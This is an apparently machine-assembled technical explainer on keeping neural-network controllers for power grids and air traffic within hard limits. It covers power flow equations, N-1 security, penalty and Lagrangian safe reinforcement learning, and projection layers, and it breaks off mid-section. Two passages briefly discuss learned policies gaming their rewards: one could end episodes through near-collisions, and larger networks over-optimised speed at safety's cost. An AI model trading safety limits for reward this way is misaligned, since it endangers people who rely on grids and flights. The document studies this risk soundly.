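# Keeping AI control of power grids and air traffic within hard safety limits

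## The limits, the decisions and what a guarantee means

People run electric power grids and air traffic control within fixed operating limits. A transmission grid carries high-voltage electricity from power stations to towns and factories. Its operators must keep the current in every line below the level that would overheat the line, and keep voltage and frequency within set ranges. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Researchers now train neural networks to propose actions for both jobs. The networks are fast and their proposals are often good, but ordinary training does not ensure that a proposed action will respect the limits. Several families of methods are meant to ensure this, some during training and some afterwards.

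A hard limit is an operating bound that a system must not cross, whatever the benefit. By contrast, an operator can trade off fuel, money and delay, accepting more of one to get less of another. Much of the difficulty in keeping AI control within hard limits arises because the mathematics of learning handles trade-offs naturally but handles hard limits badly.

### Heat, voltage and frequency

Current heats a power line, which makes it sag and can damage it. Engineers track how close a line is to its thermal limit by its loading, which is the current divided by the maximum the line may carry. A loading above 1 is an overload. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's law on running transmission grids, recognises temporary overloads that do no physical damage as long as they stay within a defined size and duration.

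Voltage must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Operators control it mostly through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe, is the same across an interconnected grid. It falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption.

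The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's first caused by overvoltage and its most severe of any kind in over 20 years, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. On the 400-kilovolt network, the upper limit was 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal, and Spain's limit was only slightly below the voltage at which generators disconnect. At 12:32:57 about 355 MW of generation tripped in Granada. Another 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first trip, Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to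 rescue a falling frequency, started but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

### Where the power goes

An operator can set a generator's output and open or close a switch, but cannot choose which line carries the power. Current divides among the available paths according to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current.

*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) works through an example of a grid with three nodes joined in a triangle by identical lines. A load at node 3 draws 200 MW. Node 1 has a generator that costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, and node 2 has one that costs 100. The line from node 1 to node 3 can carry 100 MW, and the other two can carry 200 MW each. If the cheaper generator supplied the whole load, two thirds of its output would take the direct line, because the route through node 2 has twice the impedance. That would put 133 MW on a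 line that can carry 100 MW. With all three lines in service, the cheapest option within the limits is to run both generators at 100 MW, which costs 15,000 dollars an hour. If the operator takes the direct line out of service, all the power flows through node 2 and the cheaper generator can supply the whole load. This reduces the cost to 10,000 dollars an hour but leaves the load dependent on a single line.

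The AC power flow equations describe this behaviour in general. For each node i, the active power fed in minus the power drawn out must satisfy

Pᵢ = |vᵢ| Σₘ |vₘ| (Gᵢₘ cos θᵢₘ + Bᵢₘ sin θᵢₘ)

where |v| is the voltage at a node, θᵢₘ is the difference in phase angle between nodes i and m, and G and B describe the lines. A twin equation covers reactive power. Optimal power flow is the calculation that looks for the cheapest generator outputs satisfying these equations together with the limits on generators, voltages and lines. The sines, cosines and products make the problem non-convex, so a solver can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

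Grid operators therefore often use a linear simplification called the DC approximation, named for its equations, which have the same form as those for direct current. It assumes that line resistance is negligible, that phase angles differ little between neighbouring nodes, that every voltage is at its nominal value, and that reactive flows are small. The flow on a line is then the angle difference divided by the line's reactance. This solves very fast, but the solution is always slightly wrong. Baker (2019) gives a short proof in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*. Summing the DC equations over all nodes cancels each line's flow, which appears twice with opposite signs, so total generation must equal total load. Real lines turn some power into heat, so any true solution needs more generation than load, and no set of generator outputs can meet both conditions.

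Operators know this and correct the result, usually by letting one or more generators make up the losses and adjusting the plan until the AC equations hold. The remaining errors can be large. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports large thermal violations when DC solutions are fed into an AC solver, systematically on the lines next to the generator that absorbs the mismatch. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) also reports large DC errors on a test grid of 2,869 nodes, though spreading the mismatch over several generators would have reduced them. A controller that keeps every line within its limit in the DC model may therefore still overload a real line.

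### Surviving the next failure

Grids must also stay within limits after something breaks. N-1 security requires that the rest of the grid can cope with the loss of any single component.

For example, two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, might each carry 60 MW. Each has a loading of 0.6, which is within its limit. If one failed, the other would have to carry 120 MW, a loading of 1.2, so the grid fails the N-1 test. To pass on line capacity alone, the pair can carry at most 100 MW in total, with each line at half its rating.

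A grid can also pass if its operator can correct the overload in time. Suppose a generator on the receiving side can pick up 20 MW before the surviving line overheats. Under the European Commission rules, the grid is then still in its "normal" state, because the definition counts the remedial actions available to the operator. Without such an action, the grid is in the "alert" state, which means it is within its limits now but one of the listed failures would push it beyond them. Once a limit is broken, the state is "emergency". Article 18 of the same rules also requires a grid in the normal state to meet conditions on frequency, as well as on voltages and flows.

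So N-1 security depends on the present flows, what the operator could do next and how quickly. Checking it also takes a lot of computation. For a grid with a thousand lines, fully testing one proposed action takes about a thousand further power flow calculations, one for each possible line failure.

### Keeping aircraft apart

The separation minimum is the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard values as 5 nautical miles horizontally where controllers have surveillance such as radar, and 1,000 feet vertically, rising to 2,000 feet from about 29,000 feet upwards. In airspace with reduced vertical separation, the 1,000-foot minimum extends to about 41,000 feet. Two aircraft need to keep only one of the two distances, so one may cross directly over the other with 1,000 feet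 between them. A loss of separation occurs only when they are inside both minima at once. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation.

These minima contain a large buffer. Collision-avoidance researchers commonly define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and 5 nautical miles is about sixty times that horizontal distance. But two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would close a 5-nautical-mile gap in 20 seconds.

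Three layers of control help prevent aircraft collisions. The planning layer spreads traffic in advance so that no sector of airspace receives more flights than its controllers can handle, and a planning controller may change a route before the flight reaches the sector. In the tactical layer, an executive controller watches the actual traffic and tells pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The last layer is onboard equipment that works independently of the ground and signals the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. This equipment therefore provides a backup if a learned system gives the tactical controller bad advice, which makes the system's mistakes less dangerous, provided the layers really are independent.

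### Learned policies

A policy is a rule that maps observations to an action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, either fitted to recorded data or trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual framework. At each step the system is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, the system moves to a new state, and the policy receives a reward R(s, a). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In a grid, the state might include the loading of every line and the position of every switch. An action might move a line from one busbar (a connection point inside a substation) to another, and the reward might rise with spare capacity and fall with overloads. In air traffic,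 the state includes positions, speeds and routes, and the actions are instructions to flights.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, often explores unsafe operating regions. This is one reason researchers train systems in simulators such as Grid2Op for grids and BlueSky for air traffic.

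One reason operators might want AI control, even though optimal power flow already exists, is the number of possible actions. A substation can often split its equipment between two busbars, and the combinations multiply across the grid. Han and colleagues cite a count of 3.9 × 10¹¹ possible configurations for a test grid of 14 nodes. At a millisecond per power flow calculation, trying them all would take about twelve years. Only 3.3 × 10⁵ of them, fewer than one in a million, remain under N-1 constraints. In air traffic, Vouros and colleagues gave each flight 32 possible actions, covering changes of level, course and speed and shortcuts to later waypoints. Ten flights choosing together have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

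The other answer is speed. Mussi and colleagues accept that optimal power flow can help an operator relieve an overloaded line, but say it may take too long when the options include switching as well as changing generator output. A trained neural network has done most of its computing beforehand, so it can suggest a good action almost at once and leave the operator time to study it. This speed is a reason to have the network propose actions, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should carry them out unchecked.

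### Four kinds of promise

Calling a learned controller "safe" can mean very different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts such claims into three levels: the controller is encouraged to stay within a limit, stays within it with a stated probability, or always stays within it. For grids and aircraft, it helps to split the third level by whether "always" applies to a model or to the real system.

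The weakest guarantee is that the controller does better on average, which is the purpose of adding penalties to its reward. A stricter guarantee caps the expected total cost of violations over a whole run, E[Σ cost] ≤ d. But a cap of one overloaded minute per day on average still allows 364 days without overload followed by a day with six hours of it.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) shows how far a controller's average performance can be from its worst moment. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to switch a 14-substation grid in simulation, then fitted a small decision tree to imitate it, and ran both through 100 test episodes of up to three weeks. The tree completed 59 episodes, and the other 41 ended early. The network completed 37, and a controller that did nothing completed 3. The tree also earned 23% more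 reward than the network. Yet in one of the episodes it completed, the tree briefly drove a line to a loading above 1.2. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode counted as a success and the spike was not visible in the average.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, a limit holds with probability at least p at each step. With a decision every five minutes, a year has 105,120 steps, so p = 0.999 allows about 105 violations a year. Reducing that to one a year requires a p of about 0.99999. In Brunke and colleagues' formulation, the bound also applies to each limit separately, so a grid with 1,000 lines could have an average of one line overloaded at every step and still meet a 0.999 guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that future disturbances follow the distribution used in the calculation.

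The third promise is that the controller never violates the limit in a given model. If c measures how far a quantity exceeds its limit, then c ≤ 0 must hold at every step and for every disturbance in a stated set. This can be proved mathematically. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists voltage limits in power systems among the cases that need this kind of hard safety. It says the approach requires an accurate model and an optimisation problem that has a solution, and leads to some over-caution.

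Operators and the public want the fourth promise, that the real system never crosses the limit, but no proof can establish this. According to Brunke and colleagues, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the problem is set up. A proof about a model supports a claim about a grid only when combined with empirical evidence that the grid behaves like the model.

The four promises are easy to confuse. A developer might prove that a controller never overloads a line under the DC approximation, then report its average overload in an AC simulation. A reader could then believe the fourth promise, when the evidence supports the third for the DC model and the first for the AC model. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of learned control for heating and cooling, sensibly proposes reporting violations in the same terms as the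 guarantee.

### What every guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the model is accurate. The DC approximation leaves things out, and so do models of air traffic. Vouros and colleagues' system predicts conflicts by assuming that each flight holds its present speed, and it ignores performance differences between aircraft types. A heavy aircraft that climbs more slowly than the model predicts may not be clear of other traffic in time.

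Proofs also usually assume that the controller knows the system's current state, and Brunke and colleagues say they set aside the problem of estimating it. In the Vouros system, radar tracks arrive every 30 seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 3.75 nautical miles in that time, three quarters of the minimum horizontal separation. Grid operators also have incomplete measurements. In the Iberian blackout, many generators smaller than 1 MW, such as household solar panels, also tripped, and ENTSO-E could only estimate how much generation that removed.

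A guarantee also covers only a stated range of disturbances. For N-1 security, the range is a list of failures to simulate. EU law distinguishes between the loss of a single line or generator, several simultaneous losses with a common cause, and simultaneous losses with no common cause. A grid that survives any one loss may not survive two, or a chain of generator trips in which each trip raises the voltage and sets off the next.

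The assumption that a feasible action exists, meaning one after which every limit under consideration still holds, gets the least attention. A controller that chooses a feasible action whenever there is one guarantees nothing when there is none. In the example of the two parallel lines, once one has failed and the other is carrying 120 MW, safety depends on a spare generator or on customers who can be disconnected, and learning cannot create either. The action must also be carried out in time. Spain had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, and at 12:32 on the day of the blackout about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest in by hand, and ENTSO-E found that they could not do it in time.

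## Training with penalties and limits on expected violations

The simplest way to train a policy to respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward every time it breaks the limit. This needs no equations for the grid or the aircraft, only a simulator that reports violations. But training for the highest expected reward favours breaking the limit whenever the gain is larger than the penalty.

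### A price on each violation

Suppose an action earns 10 points of reward but has a 0.5% chance of overloading a line, and each overload carries a 1,000-point penalty. The expected penalty is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points, so the action earns a net 5 points on average and training reinforces it. A controller that takes this action 200 times a day will overload the line about once a day. The training has worked correctly, since refusing the action would earn less.

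A penalty above 2,000 points would deter this action, but not every risky one. At 2,500 points, an action with the same 10-point gain and a 0.1% risk has an expected penalty of 2.5 points, so it is still worth taking. For any finite penalty M, the best policy takes every action that gains 10 points and has a risk below 10/M.

Very large penalties also make learning noisy. In the example, the penalty on each try is either 0 or 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of about 71, seven times the gain. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. It takes about 5,000 tries to reduce the standard error of the average to one point. A kind of violation that never happens in training adds nothing to the estimate, however large the penalty.

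*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes the same dilemma. The policy may ignore the limit if the penalty is too low, but it becomes over-cautious and stops exploring if the penalty is too high. The policy may also hover near the limit and occasionally cross it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* that developers soften hard limits because gradient-based learning needs information about which small changes to the policy would help. A hard limit indicates only whether an action was feasible.

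### Letting training set the price

Instead of guessing the right penalty, a developer can state how much violation is acceptable and let the training find the price. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to the usual states, actions and rewards, for example 1 for each overload, and a budget d for the total:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

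Here π is the policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The standard way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which may not be negative. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

This works because the solution to the original problem is the policy that does best against an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without limit. If the policy stays within budget, the opponent's best choice is to make the second term zero.

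In practice, training reverses the order, looking for the best policy at a given λ and then adjusting λ. In general, the reversal gives only an upper bound on the reward that a policy within budget can earn. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λc. That is the hand-set penalty again, except that λ now responds to the violations observed. Each round of this "primal-dual" training has four steps:

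1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate J_R and J_C from the records, usually with two neural networks called critics, which predict future reward and future cost.
3. Move the policy's parameters θ a little in the direction that improves the penalised reward: θ ← θ + η ∇(J_R − λJ_C), where η is a step size.
4. Adjust the multiplier. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so making L smaller means setting λ ← max(0, λ + κ(J_C − d)), where κ is another step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

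In the earlier example, suppose each overload counts as 1, the budget is 0.5 overloads a day, and there is no discounting. With λ at 1,000, the best policy takes the risky action all 200 times and causes one overload a day. If κ is 100, λ rises by 50 each round and reaches 2,000 after 20 rounds, where the expected penalty equals the gain from the action. Just above 2,000, the best policy never takes the action, overloads drop to zero, and λ starts to fall again. λ therefore hovers around 2,000 while the policy switches between always and never taking the action, although the true solution is to take it half the time. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists this kind of oscillation among the method's weaknesses.

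Constrained policy optimisation limits how far each update can move the policy, and within that range looks for the best update whose estimated cost fits the budget. A later variant first improves the reward, then moves to the nearest policy within budget. These methods need a lot of computation for large problems and are hard to combine with other kinds of reinforcement learning. Like penalty methods, they control an estimate of expected cost.

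### What a budget permits

In the example, the solution causes one overload every two days, or about 180 a year, which is the most the constraint allows. Training also tends to produce violations where they increase reward the most. On a grid, that could well be during the hours of heaviest demand, when an overload is most dangerous.

If costs are never negative, setting d to zero requires violations to have zero probability, but the algorithm can only check this using an estimate of the expected cost. If a policy overloads a line once in 10,000 steps on average and each training round covers 1,000 steps, about 90% of rounds will contain no overload and leave λ unchanged. When an overload does occur, λ rises, and with a zero budget nothing can lower it again. The policy may then become very cautious about the risks it has met while failing to account for others. A critic can predict costs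 for situations it has rarely seen, but those predictions can be wrong.

How violations are measured also matters. One study in the same review adds up how far each node's voltage lies outside a band of 5% either side of nominal. One node far outside the band can then count as much as ten nodes slightly outside it, though the single large violation is much more likely to trip equipment. According to the review, Lagrangian methods encourage a policy to respect limits but cannot guarantee that it will. The review adds that most power-system limits must hold at every instant, although a cumulative budget can suit some voltage and line limits that allow brief excursions.

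### Fewer violations on simulated grids

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy trained only to save money with one trained by the Lagrangian method. Each policy decided how to run 54 generators on a standard 118-node test grid for every half hour of a day. Both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The money-saving policy cost £1.58 million a day and overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations. The Lagrangian policy cut the overload rate to 6% and eliminated shortfalls in reserve capacity, but cost £3.50 million a day, compared with £4.34 million for keeping every generator on.

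Performance also worsened outside the training conditions. The Lagrangian policy's overload rate rose to 16% when Pan and colleagues reduced every line's rating to 85%, and was 9% when they instead raised demand by 15%. It still did much better than the money-saving policy, which had rates of 49% and 41%. But a budget applies to the simulated training conditions, and λ stops adjusting when training stops. The task also used the DC approximation, so the full AC equations might give different rates.

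Results for voltage look better. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026) covers a local distribution grid with many solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries, adapted from a standard 123-node test case. One neural network forecasts charging demand, and a policy trained by the Lagrangian method coordinates the equipment every 15 minutes. Adding the constraint to the algorithm reduced the average voltage violation from 0.0011 to 0.0002 per unit, where 1 per unit is the nominal voltage. The net reward rose by 31%, so the constraint did not make the policy worse at its main job. The method kept voltages about as secure as optimal power flow did, with lower line losses, and took 53 milliseconds per decision.

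That is a large improvement, but a single 15-minute violation of 0.019 per unit in an otherwise clean day would give the same average.

A combined cost can let one type of violation mask another. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) therefore uses separate critics for voltage and line loading, and combines their signals only when updating the policy.

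Zhang and colleagues tackled the harder problem of switching lines and busbars. Their safety cost is a weighted sum of the share of nodes with bad voltages (weight 0.9) and the share of overloaded lines (weight 0.1). They use a language model only during training. Every 200 steps, it reviews past actions that earned little reward and suggests alternatives. The simulator tries each valid suggestion, and the result is added to the training data.

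On a 36-substation grid, the resulting policy had at least one overloaded line in 0.817% of time steps and at least one voltage outside its limits in 1.441%. Over a year of five-minute steps, that overload rate would amount to about 72 hours with an overloaded line. Without the additions, the same basic algorithm had rates of 2.486% and 7.073%. On a 118-node grid, the new policy's rates were 0.418% and 1.731%. The larger grid's rates make the policy look safer than it was, because the simulated grid stayed up for only 357 steps on average, or about 30 hours, and no overloads are recorded after a collapse.

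It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues also added their safety-trained algorithm, without the new language-model step, to an earlier method called ACE. This reduced violations on the larger grid, but on the smaller one overloads rose from 1.379% to 1.496% and voltage violations from 2.463% to 3.666%. The published settings may explain why. The policy is penalized only if the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but the network that predicts it can only output values below 1. With the settings as printed, the penalty is always zero and the multiplier never changes. The safety critic could still affect the policy indirectly, because it shares part of its network with the reward critic. If the code matches the printed settings, most of the gain probably came from the language model's examples.

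### Near-collisions in simulated airspace

In air traffic, *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hard separation minimum of 10 km between aircraft at the same level, then relaxes it into fixed penalties so the policy can explore. The policy earns 1 point for reaching the destination and loses 0.5 points for a loss of separation. A near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 0.2 km at the same level, subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. The system, Diffusion-AC, builds each action by refining random noise in ten steps, which lets it keep several solutions to a conflict available, such as turning or climbing, where many other methods settle on one.

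The simulator covers an area of 400 by 400 km with three flight levels and 12 crossing airways. The policy controls one aircraft, and the others fly straight ahead at 800 km/h without reacting. Training began with 3 other aircraft and worked up to 36. Li and colleagues then ran 1,000 test episodes at each of three traffic densities, with the following shares of episodes containing each event:

| Other aircraft | Loss of separation, Diffusion-AC | Loss of separation, PPO | Near-collision, Diffusion-AC | Near-collision, PPO |
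|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 36 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 48 | 2.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

Diffusion-AC is clearly safer than PPO here, but their rewards are nearly the same. PPO earned slightly more reward during training. In the densest tests, PPO's near-collision rate was about five times Diffusion-AC's, while their total rewards differed by about 2%. Diffusion-AC's average score in those tests was about −96 for flying to the destination and −2 for safety. Over some 300 steps, ordinary flying therefore lost about 0.3 points a step, so the 1-point penalty for a near-collision equaled about three steps of flying. A near-collision also ended the episode, which prevented further losses from flying. The penalty is therefore a weak deterrent, although the policy does not seem to have learned to end episodes this way.

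One of the system's settings, which controls how estimated rewards influence the choice of action, trades safety for completed flights. Raising it from 0.1 to 1, the value Li and colleagues chose, increased the share of flights that reached their destination from 90.9% to 94.1%, but also increased near-collisions from 0.88% to 1.20%.

The true near-collision rates could be higher than the reported ones. Each simulated step lasts about 30 seconds, in which two aircraft flying toward each other at 800 km/h get 13 km closer. If the simulator checks distances only once per step, they could pass through each other between checks.

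*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) studies aircraft that can hover, such as air taxis. Every aircraft follows the same learned policy, which can only speed it up, slow it down or hold its speed. The penalty is 100 points for a near-collision, within 500 feet, and smaller for a predicted or actual loss of the 5-nautical-mile separation. Aziz and Wei trained the policy in the BlueSky simulator, in a sector with a 30-nautical-mile radius, two routes and up to 20 aircraft. The tests added three unfamiliar route layouts.

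The best version had 0.002 near-collisions per episode, or about one every 500 episodes. But it did not keep the aircraft 5 nautical miles apart. An average episode included 678 seconds of lost separation, summed over all pairs of aircraft. With randomly generated routes and seven or more aircraft at once, this rose to 3,626 seconds, about an hour, with 0.009 near-collisions per episode. Five nautical miles is a generous distance for aircraft flying at 60 to 120 knots, and changing speed alone cannot solve every conflict. Even so, the near-collision count alone would make the policy look much better at respecting limits than it is.

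A larger version of the network kept closest to the aircraft's preferred speeds but had the most near-collisions, at 0.037 per episode. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger networks may have optimized too heavily for the speed reward, which is available at every step without a conflict.

Their simulator removes aircraft after a near-collision. The simulator in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) does the same and imposes a penalty of 1 point. Removing aircraft makes traffic lighter just after the policy has failed, so the tests cannot show whether one failure would have led to another.

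### A policy that seldom needs correcting

Penalties and budgets are still useful when a separate component checks the policy's actions. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, a perfect check would have needed to intervene in 36% of evaluations with the money-saving policy, but in only 6% with the Lagrangian one. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) takes this combined approach for small drones, placing a safety filter over a learned policy that adjusts their speeds to keep them 100 metres apart. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, Jin (2025) likewise looks for formal guarantees from methods that act while the system is running.

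Fewer interventions mean less computation and fewer sudden changes of plan. Good training can also make the remaining corrections easier, because a policy that ignores limits may steer the system into a state with no feasible action. Aziz and Wei penalise predicted conflicts as well as actual ones, which encourages the policy to act while there is still room to manoeuvre.

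## Correcting a network's output to satisfy the grid's equations

A correction layer is a calculation that adjusts a neural network's proposed action until it satisfies the limits. Researchers have developed such layers mainly for networks that replace optimal power flow calculations, where the limits are known equations and the outputs are quantities such as megawatts and volts. Opening or closing a switch is a yes-or-no choice that can't be adjusted slightly, so it needs other checks.

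A neural network that replaces optimal power flow takes the demand at every node and returns the generator outputs, often with voltages. Developers train it on thousands of cases that a solver has worked out, or train it directly to lower the generation cost. It answers in milliseconds, but a nearly correct answer can still break a limit. The cheapest dispatch (the set of generator outputs) usually runs some generators and lines at their limits, so a small error can take one of them over. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on a 300-node grid under the DC approximation, yet still broke network limits. Moving generation from one place to another can overload a line while barely changing the total cost.

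### The nearest feasible dispatch

Projection replaces a proposed action with the nearest feasible one. If y is the proposal and C is the set of feasible actions, the projection is the point z in C that minimises the squared distance ‖z − y‖².

Suppose generators A and B must supply exactly 100 MW between them, A can produce at most 50 MW, and the network outputs 65 MW for A and 40 MW for B. The total is 5 MW too high, and A is 15 MW over its cap. Taking 2.5 MW off each generator would correct the total but leave A at 62.5 MW, still over its cap. Since B must produce 100 − A, the squared distance from the network's output is (A − 65)² + (60 − A)². This distance shrinks as A rises towards 62.5, but A cannot exceed 50. The projection, which is the feasible output closest to the network's, is therefore 50 MW from each generator.

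If B is capped at 45 MW, the generators can together supply at most 95 MW, which is 5 MW short of demand, so no feasible answer exists and the projection is undefined. Someone has to start another generator or disconnect that much demand. A correction layer needs a way to detect this, because a program that always returns numbers will return them even when no feasible answer exists.

Projection also does not account for cost, so the nearest feasible dispatch may be expensive, particularly if the network's proposal was far from feasible. Developers can reduce this problem by including the projection in training. *Pinet* (2025) describes a projection layer that can be added to any neural network and computes the training loss from the corrected output. This trains the network to make proposals that are cheap after correction.

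### Exact corrections for linear limits

Linear limits, such as generator caps and line-flow limits in the DC approximation, define a convex region, so any weighted average of two feasible dispatches is also feasible. If the region is not empty, each dispatch the network proposes has exactly one nearest point in it. Several methods use this property, and they differ in how much computation they need.

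Economic dispatch is the simplest case. Generators split a total demand, each within its own range, and the calculation ignores the transmission lines. A repair layer can correct the network's output in one pass by clipping each generator's output to its range and then sharing any shortfall in proportion to spare capacity. In the first example, clipping gives 50 and 40 MW. Generator A has no spare capacity, so B takes the missing 10 MW. This rule keeps every generator within its cap as long as the total spare capacity covers the shortfall, which a single comparison can check.

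*Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses projection to repair generator dispatch. During training, a softened projection lets the network learn from small changes. In operation, an iterative hard projection enforces the constraints exactly. A further learned stage refines the dispatch towards the cheapest one. A learned stage after a projection can break the constraints again, so the final dispatch is certain to satisfy them only if a projection comes last.

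A gauge map avoids proposing infeasible actions in the first place. Suppose B's cap is 80 MW. A must then produce between 20 and 50 MW, with B supplying the rest. The network can output a number u between −1 and 1, and the map sets A to 35 + 15u. Whatever the network does, the dispatch is feasible. With many generators, the linear limits aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ form a polytope, a region with flat faces. The map starts from a point c strictly inside it and measures how far a direction v reaches towards the nearest face, using the gauge

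γ(v) = maxᵢ (aᵢ·v) / (bᵢ − aᵢ·c)

This equals 1 when c + v lies exactly on the boundary. If v is a non-zero network output with every entry between −1 and 1, and ‖v‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value, then the action

y = c + v ‖v‖∞ / γ(v)

always lies inside the polytope or on its boundary. The map needs no iterations, but it does need the interior point c, which changes with demand and may take an optimisation of its own to find. If the limits leave no interior, there is no such point.

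HardNet, which Min and Azizan introduced in 2024, uses a closed-form correction when the constraints have a suitable structure. In the first example, let d_A and d_B be the reductions in the two generators' outputs. Removing the surplus requires d_A + d_B = 5, and bringing A down to its cap requires d_A = 15. Then d_B = −10, so one step brings both generators to 50 MW. If a quantity is already within its limit, a formula of this kind keeps it at its present value, so the result is not always the nearest feasible point. The formula can also fail when there are more limits than outputs. For example, if B has a cap of 60 MW, the formula adds the equation d_B = 0, which contradicts the other two, even though running both generators at 50 MW satisfies every limit.

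For more general convex sets, Pinet treats the feasible region as the intersection of two simpler sets and projects onto each in turn. In the example, one set could contain the dispatches that respect the caps, and the other could contain the dispatches that total 100 MW. Clipping the proposal gives 50 and 40. Adding 5 MW to each corrects the total but puts A at 55, which is 5 MW over its cap. Clipping and rebalancing again puts A at 52.5, and the excess keeps halving, to about 0.01 MW after ten rounds. Pinet uses a refinement called the Douglas-Rachford method, which converges to the feasible point nearest the proposal, whereas simple alternation may converge to a different one. Both methods satisfy the constraints exactly only in the limit, so a layer that stops early leaves a small violation.

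*Loop-OPF* (2026) builds the network's layers from the steps of an optimisation algorithm. For convex problems such as DC optimal power flow, the output is feasible and optimal once the steps converge. The network can also adapt to grid layouts it was not trained on.

Tests on the DC problem support these guarantees. Liu and colleagues took a network trained with violation penalties and projected its output onto the DC limits, which reduced violations to numerical precision on grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes. On the largest grid, projection raised the time per case from 0.5 to 11.3 milliseconds and the average cost from 0.02% to 0.56% above the optimum. These increases are modest, but the projection removes only violations in the DC model, whose solutions never satisfy the AC equations exactly.

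### Why the AC equations weaken the guarantee

In the AC equations, the flow on a line depends on the sine of θ, the angle between the voltages at its two ends. For example, a lossless line that carries 1,000 sin θ MW at nominal voltage carries nothing at 0° and 866 MW at 60°. The average of these two states is 433 MW at 30°, but the line carries 500 MW at that angle. The average is therefore not a valid state, so the feasible set is not convex. As a result, a proposal may have several nearest feasible points, and a method that always moves towards lower violation can get stuck while a limit is still broken.

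DC3, an early method that Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021, has the network predict some of the variables and solves the equations for the rest. It then uses gradient steps to reduce any violations of the inequalities. In the two-generator example, the network would predict 65 MW for A, and the balance equation would give 35 MW for B. The gradient steps would then move output from A to B while keeping the total at 100 MW. For an AC grid, the network can predict generator settings, and a power flow calculation can find the resulting voltages and flows. If the calculation converges, the result satisfies the equations to within the solver's tolerance, but it may still violate a limit after the gradient steps.

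In practice, the power flow calculation can fail to converge. For AC tests, Liu and colleagues fed each method's proposed generator settings into an ordinary power flow calculation. On the 300-node grid, it converged for only 37.8% of the proposals from a graph neural network, a type of network that follows the grid's layout, and for 3.3% of those from a method that predicts which limits will be active. For most of the other methods, it always converged.

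FSNet drops the separation between equations and inequalities. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, start from the network's prediction and minimise the total violation

φ(s) = ‖h(s)‖² + ‖max(g(s), 0)‖²

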